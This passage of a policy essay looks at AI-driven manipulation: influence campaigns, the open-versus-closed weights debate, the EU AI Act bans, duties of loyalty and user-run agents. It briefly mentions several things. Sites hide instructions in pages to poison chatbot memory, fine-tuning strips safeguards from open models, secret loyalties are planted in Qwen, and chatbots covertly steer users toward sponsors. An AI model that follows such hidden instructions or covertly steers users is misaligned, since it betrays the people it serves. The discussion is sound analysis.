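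Refusals by a closed model don't necessarily stop a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Later that month, the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports also mentioned local copies of the open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen, though OpenAI doesn't show that they wrote the posts about Takaichi.

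The campaign reached almost nobody. Its most popular meme on the image-sharing site Pixiv had 108 views, and its YouTube videos had fewer than ten each. OpenAI learned of the campaign only because the user kept using ChatGPT for paperwork. If he had used a local model for that too, OpenAI would not have found out.

Some manipulators still choose closed models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts and create images. One group blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI banned the accounts, and most of the posts it found had attracted little or no engagement. OpenAI has an interest in public opinion of data centres and Chinese competitors, but its low estimate of the campaigns'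 impact doesn't obviously serve that interest.

These cases can't show whether open or closed models do more harm, because a company can search its own records for suspicious customers, while outsiders usually find a campaign that uses local models only when its operators make a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or more effective than manipulation by humans. It notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. Cheap text therefore helps a propagandist less than a large audience would.

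### Do open weights spread power or put it out of reach?

Critics of open weights argue that developers who publish them lose ways to stop misuse. A company that runs a closed model can check who its customers are, look for abuse and cut people off. Casper and colleagues explain that developers can do none of this when anyone can run a copy, and they report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also warns of misuse that nobody can monitor, but acknowledges that open weights decentralise power.

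*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that users of open weights can remove any hidden label that marks text as AI-generated. Mass persuasion then becomes cheaper and harder to trace. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, helped write the framework, so companies that sell closed models aren't the only ones to raise this concern.

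The opposing view is that closed models give a few companies and governments too much power. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect that AI assistants run by big technology companies will know their users as well as a close friend does, and use that knowledge to serve the company. Schneier on Security raises a similar worry about chatbots that quietly favour whichever business or political party has paid. Hackenburg and colleagues' work also gives this view some support, because the largest gain in persuasion came from OpenAI's own post-training, which outsiders can't inspect or copy.

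The two views predict different things.

| | Open weights help manipulators | Closed models concentrate power |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Manipulators will move to models that no company can withdraw | Companies or governments will steer the people who rely on their models |
| Evidence for | CopyCop's use of Llama; local models in the Chinese user's reports | Experiments in which hidden instructions changed what people chose; censorship in DeepSeek's models |
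| Evidence against | Some campaigns still use ChatGPT, and several of those using AI reached few people | Little public evidence of deliberate, secret steering by the leading American companies |

DeepSeek is mixed evidence. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) uses it as an example of how a developer can promote particular opinions through its choice of training data. Publishing the weights didn't stop the Chinese government from influencing the model, but it let Perplexity make a less censored version and let outsiders find the censorship that remained.

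The lack of evidence that the leading American companies steer their users is only mildly reassuring, because steering would be hard to detect. A company with 700 million weekly users could affect 700,000 people by changing the mind of one user in a thousand. CopyCop would first have to find a way to reach those people, who already use the company's product.

Concentrated power therefore seems the more immediate danger for someone who asks a chatbot for advice. Withdrawing every open-weight model would not protect a saver from her bank's chatbot. Open weights are a greater threat to people who read posts and articles by strangers, and that threat could grow if AI can cheaply hold long conversations with voters who don't know they are talking to a machine.

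New restrictions on open weights would also come too late to stop some of this. CopyCop's model dates from 2024, has only 8 billion parameters, and has already been widely copied. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the current frontier, where they think decisions about release matter most. A rule with that scope could stop manipulators from getting much more persuasive models, but they would keep the ones they already have.

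### The European ban on manipulative AI

Some protections don't require users to change a setting. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain kinds of manipulation. The main ban covers AI systems that meet four conditions.

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
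3. They lead someone to make a decision that the person would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The fourth condition may exclude much everyday steering. If the bank's chatbot misled the saver into choosing a fund that charged 1.5% a year instead of 0.2%, she would lose about $130 in the first year. A regulator might not consider that significant. But the ban also covers harm to groups, and 100,000 customers like her would together lose $13 million.

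A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation and are likely to cause significant harm. It might apply to a chatbot that promotes payday loans to someone who can't pay the rent, as most of the models did in Wu and colleagues' tests.

Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the bans. In August 2026, the European Commission gained separate powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month.

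Proving that a chatbot changed someone's decision would be difficult. A regulator would ideally run the chatbot with and without the suspicious instruction, which requires access to the system prompt and the model. The saver doesn't have to do anything for the ban to protect her, but someone has to find the instruction. The ban would also do little about operators in Moscow, because European regulators can't easily fine them.

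Kapoor and colleagues considered it highly unlikely that the United States would pass a comparable federal law.

### A duty of loyalty

Another approach would require companies to act in their users' interests. US law already requires this of some professionals, such as registered investment advisers, who owe their clients a fiduciary duty that includes a duty of loyalty. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries" with similar duties.

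A duty of loyalty could cover cases that the AI Act's ban misses. If the bank owed the saver this duty, instructing its chatbot to favour the bank's own expensive funds could be a breach even if each customer lost only a little. The saver also wouldn't have to prove that the chatbot had used a deceptive technique.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company funded by advertising can't easily be loyal to its users while serving its shareholders. The company might have to change its whole business if a court took a duty of loyalty seriously, but otherwise it could call itself loyal and carry on as before.

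Disclosure could create another loophole. Investment advisers can often deal with a conflict of interest by explaining it fully and getting the client's informed consent. For a chatbot, that might mean just a label and a box to tick, and labels had no clear effect on people's choices in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. A strict duty would have to forbid some conflicts even when the customer has agreed to them.

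It is also unclear what loyalty requires when people's immediate wishes conflict with their considered ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this conflict as a problem for training models to support users' autonomy or wellbeing. Loyalty might require a chatbot to refuse the saver's request to endorse her favourite fund, or to respect that request.

### Who sets the default

Developers can protect people by training their models to resist certain instructions from operators. In the flight test, some models recommended the sponsored ticket far more often than others, which suggests that training already makes a large difference. If developers trained their models never to promote a sponsor without disclosing the sponsorship, the customers of every business that used those models would be protected.

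However, a developer that can stop thousands of businesses from steering their customers can also decide which steering to allow, including its own. The choice of default therefore raises the same question about the developer's power as the dispute about closed models. Publishing the rule and letting outsiders test it would help, because they could at least see whether the developer followed it.

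Someone other than the developer could set the default. A browser, for example, could add Maier and colleagues' request for a table whenever its user opened a booking chatbot. If 30% of travellers used that browser, sponsored recommendations would fall to about 33% on average, and none of those travellers would need to know about the request. The booking site might well respond by telling its chatbot to refuse requests for tables.

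Governments could also provide models. Schneier on Security recommends "Public AI", which government agencies would build and run under public oversight. This would reduce people's dependence on advertisers. But a government can have aims of its own, as DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen Square show, so a public model would need independent audits at least as much as a private one.

### Agents that work for the user

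The traveller could use her own agent instead of making the booking site's chatbot act in her interest. An agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out tasks, such as searching several websites and buying a ticket. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish platform agents, which serve the company that runs them, from agent advocates, which serve only the user.

Suppose the traveller tells an agent advocate to find the cheapest flight with no more than one stop. The agent collects offers from several sites, ignores the sales pitches and shows her the best three. It could do the same with funds for the saver, including those her bank doesn't sell. Any persuasive conversation would then take place between two AI systems, and the user would read only the result.

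Kapoor and colleagues argue that this can't happen on a large scale without several changes.

- **Independent models:** agent companies need capable models that the big platforms can't withdraw, and affordable computing power to run them.
- **Access:** regulators need to stop platforms from blocking agents that work for users.
- **Common standards:** agents need shared ways to communicate, and credentials that show who is responsible for them.
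- **Policing:** independent clearinghouses would watch for agents that collude with or manipulate one another.

Few people are expected to build their own agents. Small companies would build them with open-weight models, and everyone else would choose one of their products. Those companies would be intermediaries, like the repair shops that fix tractors for farmers who can't do it themselves.

The proposal has serious weaknesses, several of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers don't know how to guarantee that an agent is loyal. A company that starts out serving its users may later find that selling their attention pays better, much as the maker of Adblock Plus charges large advertisers to let their ads through its blocker. Many people may also prefer an agent from a company they already use because it's convenient.

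A dishonest website could also target the agent by hiding instructions in its pages, as the companies in Microsoft's study did to get promotional notes into chatbots' memories. An agent may be better than a tired traveller at ignoring false urgency, but it may also follow hidden instructions that she would never have seen. If it can spend her money, a successful trick costs her more than a bad recommendation would.

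Kapoor and colleagues argue that agents improve on the likely alternative, even if they don't solve every problem. This is plausible when the user's goal is easy to state, such as finding a cheap flight. It is less convincing for companion chatbots, because a lonely user wants the conversation itself and can't send an agent to have it for her.

### What these protections still need from users

Bans, duties of loyalty and good defaults don't require most people to do anything, but they rely on a few people having extensive control over the models, because someone has to test them. Much of the research on how to do that uses open weights. Sheshadri and colleagues built their 56 test models from Meta's Llama, and Lamerton and Roger planted secret loyalties in Qwen. If every model were closed, researchers could do this kind of work only with a company's permission.

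With agents, protection depends more directly on user control. An agent company can promise loyalty, but its customers have little protection if they can't leave when it breaks the promise. Leaving gets harder as the agent learns more about them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want governments to apply data-portability rules to agents from the start, so that people can take what an agent has learned about them to a competitor. Open weights also help because a new company can offer the same model.

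Users also have to say what they want. An agent can compare the charges on 200 funds, but it can't infer from them how much risk a saver is willing to take or when she will need the money. If she leaves those questions to the agent, its designer will in effect answer them for her. Even if she answers them herself, a loyal agent may always agree with her if she tells it to.
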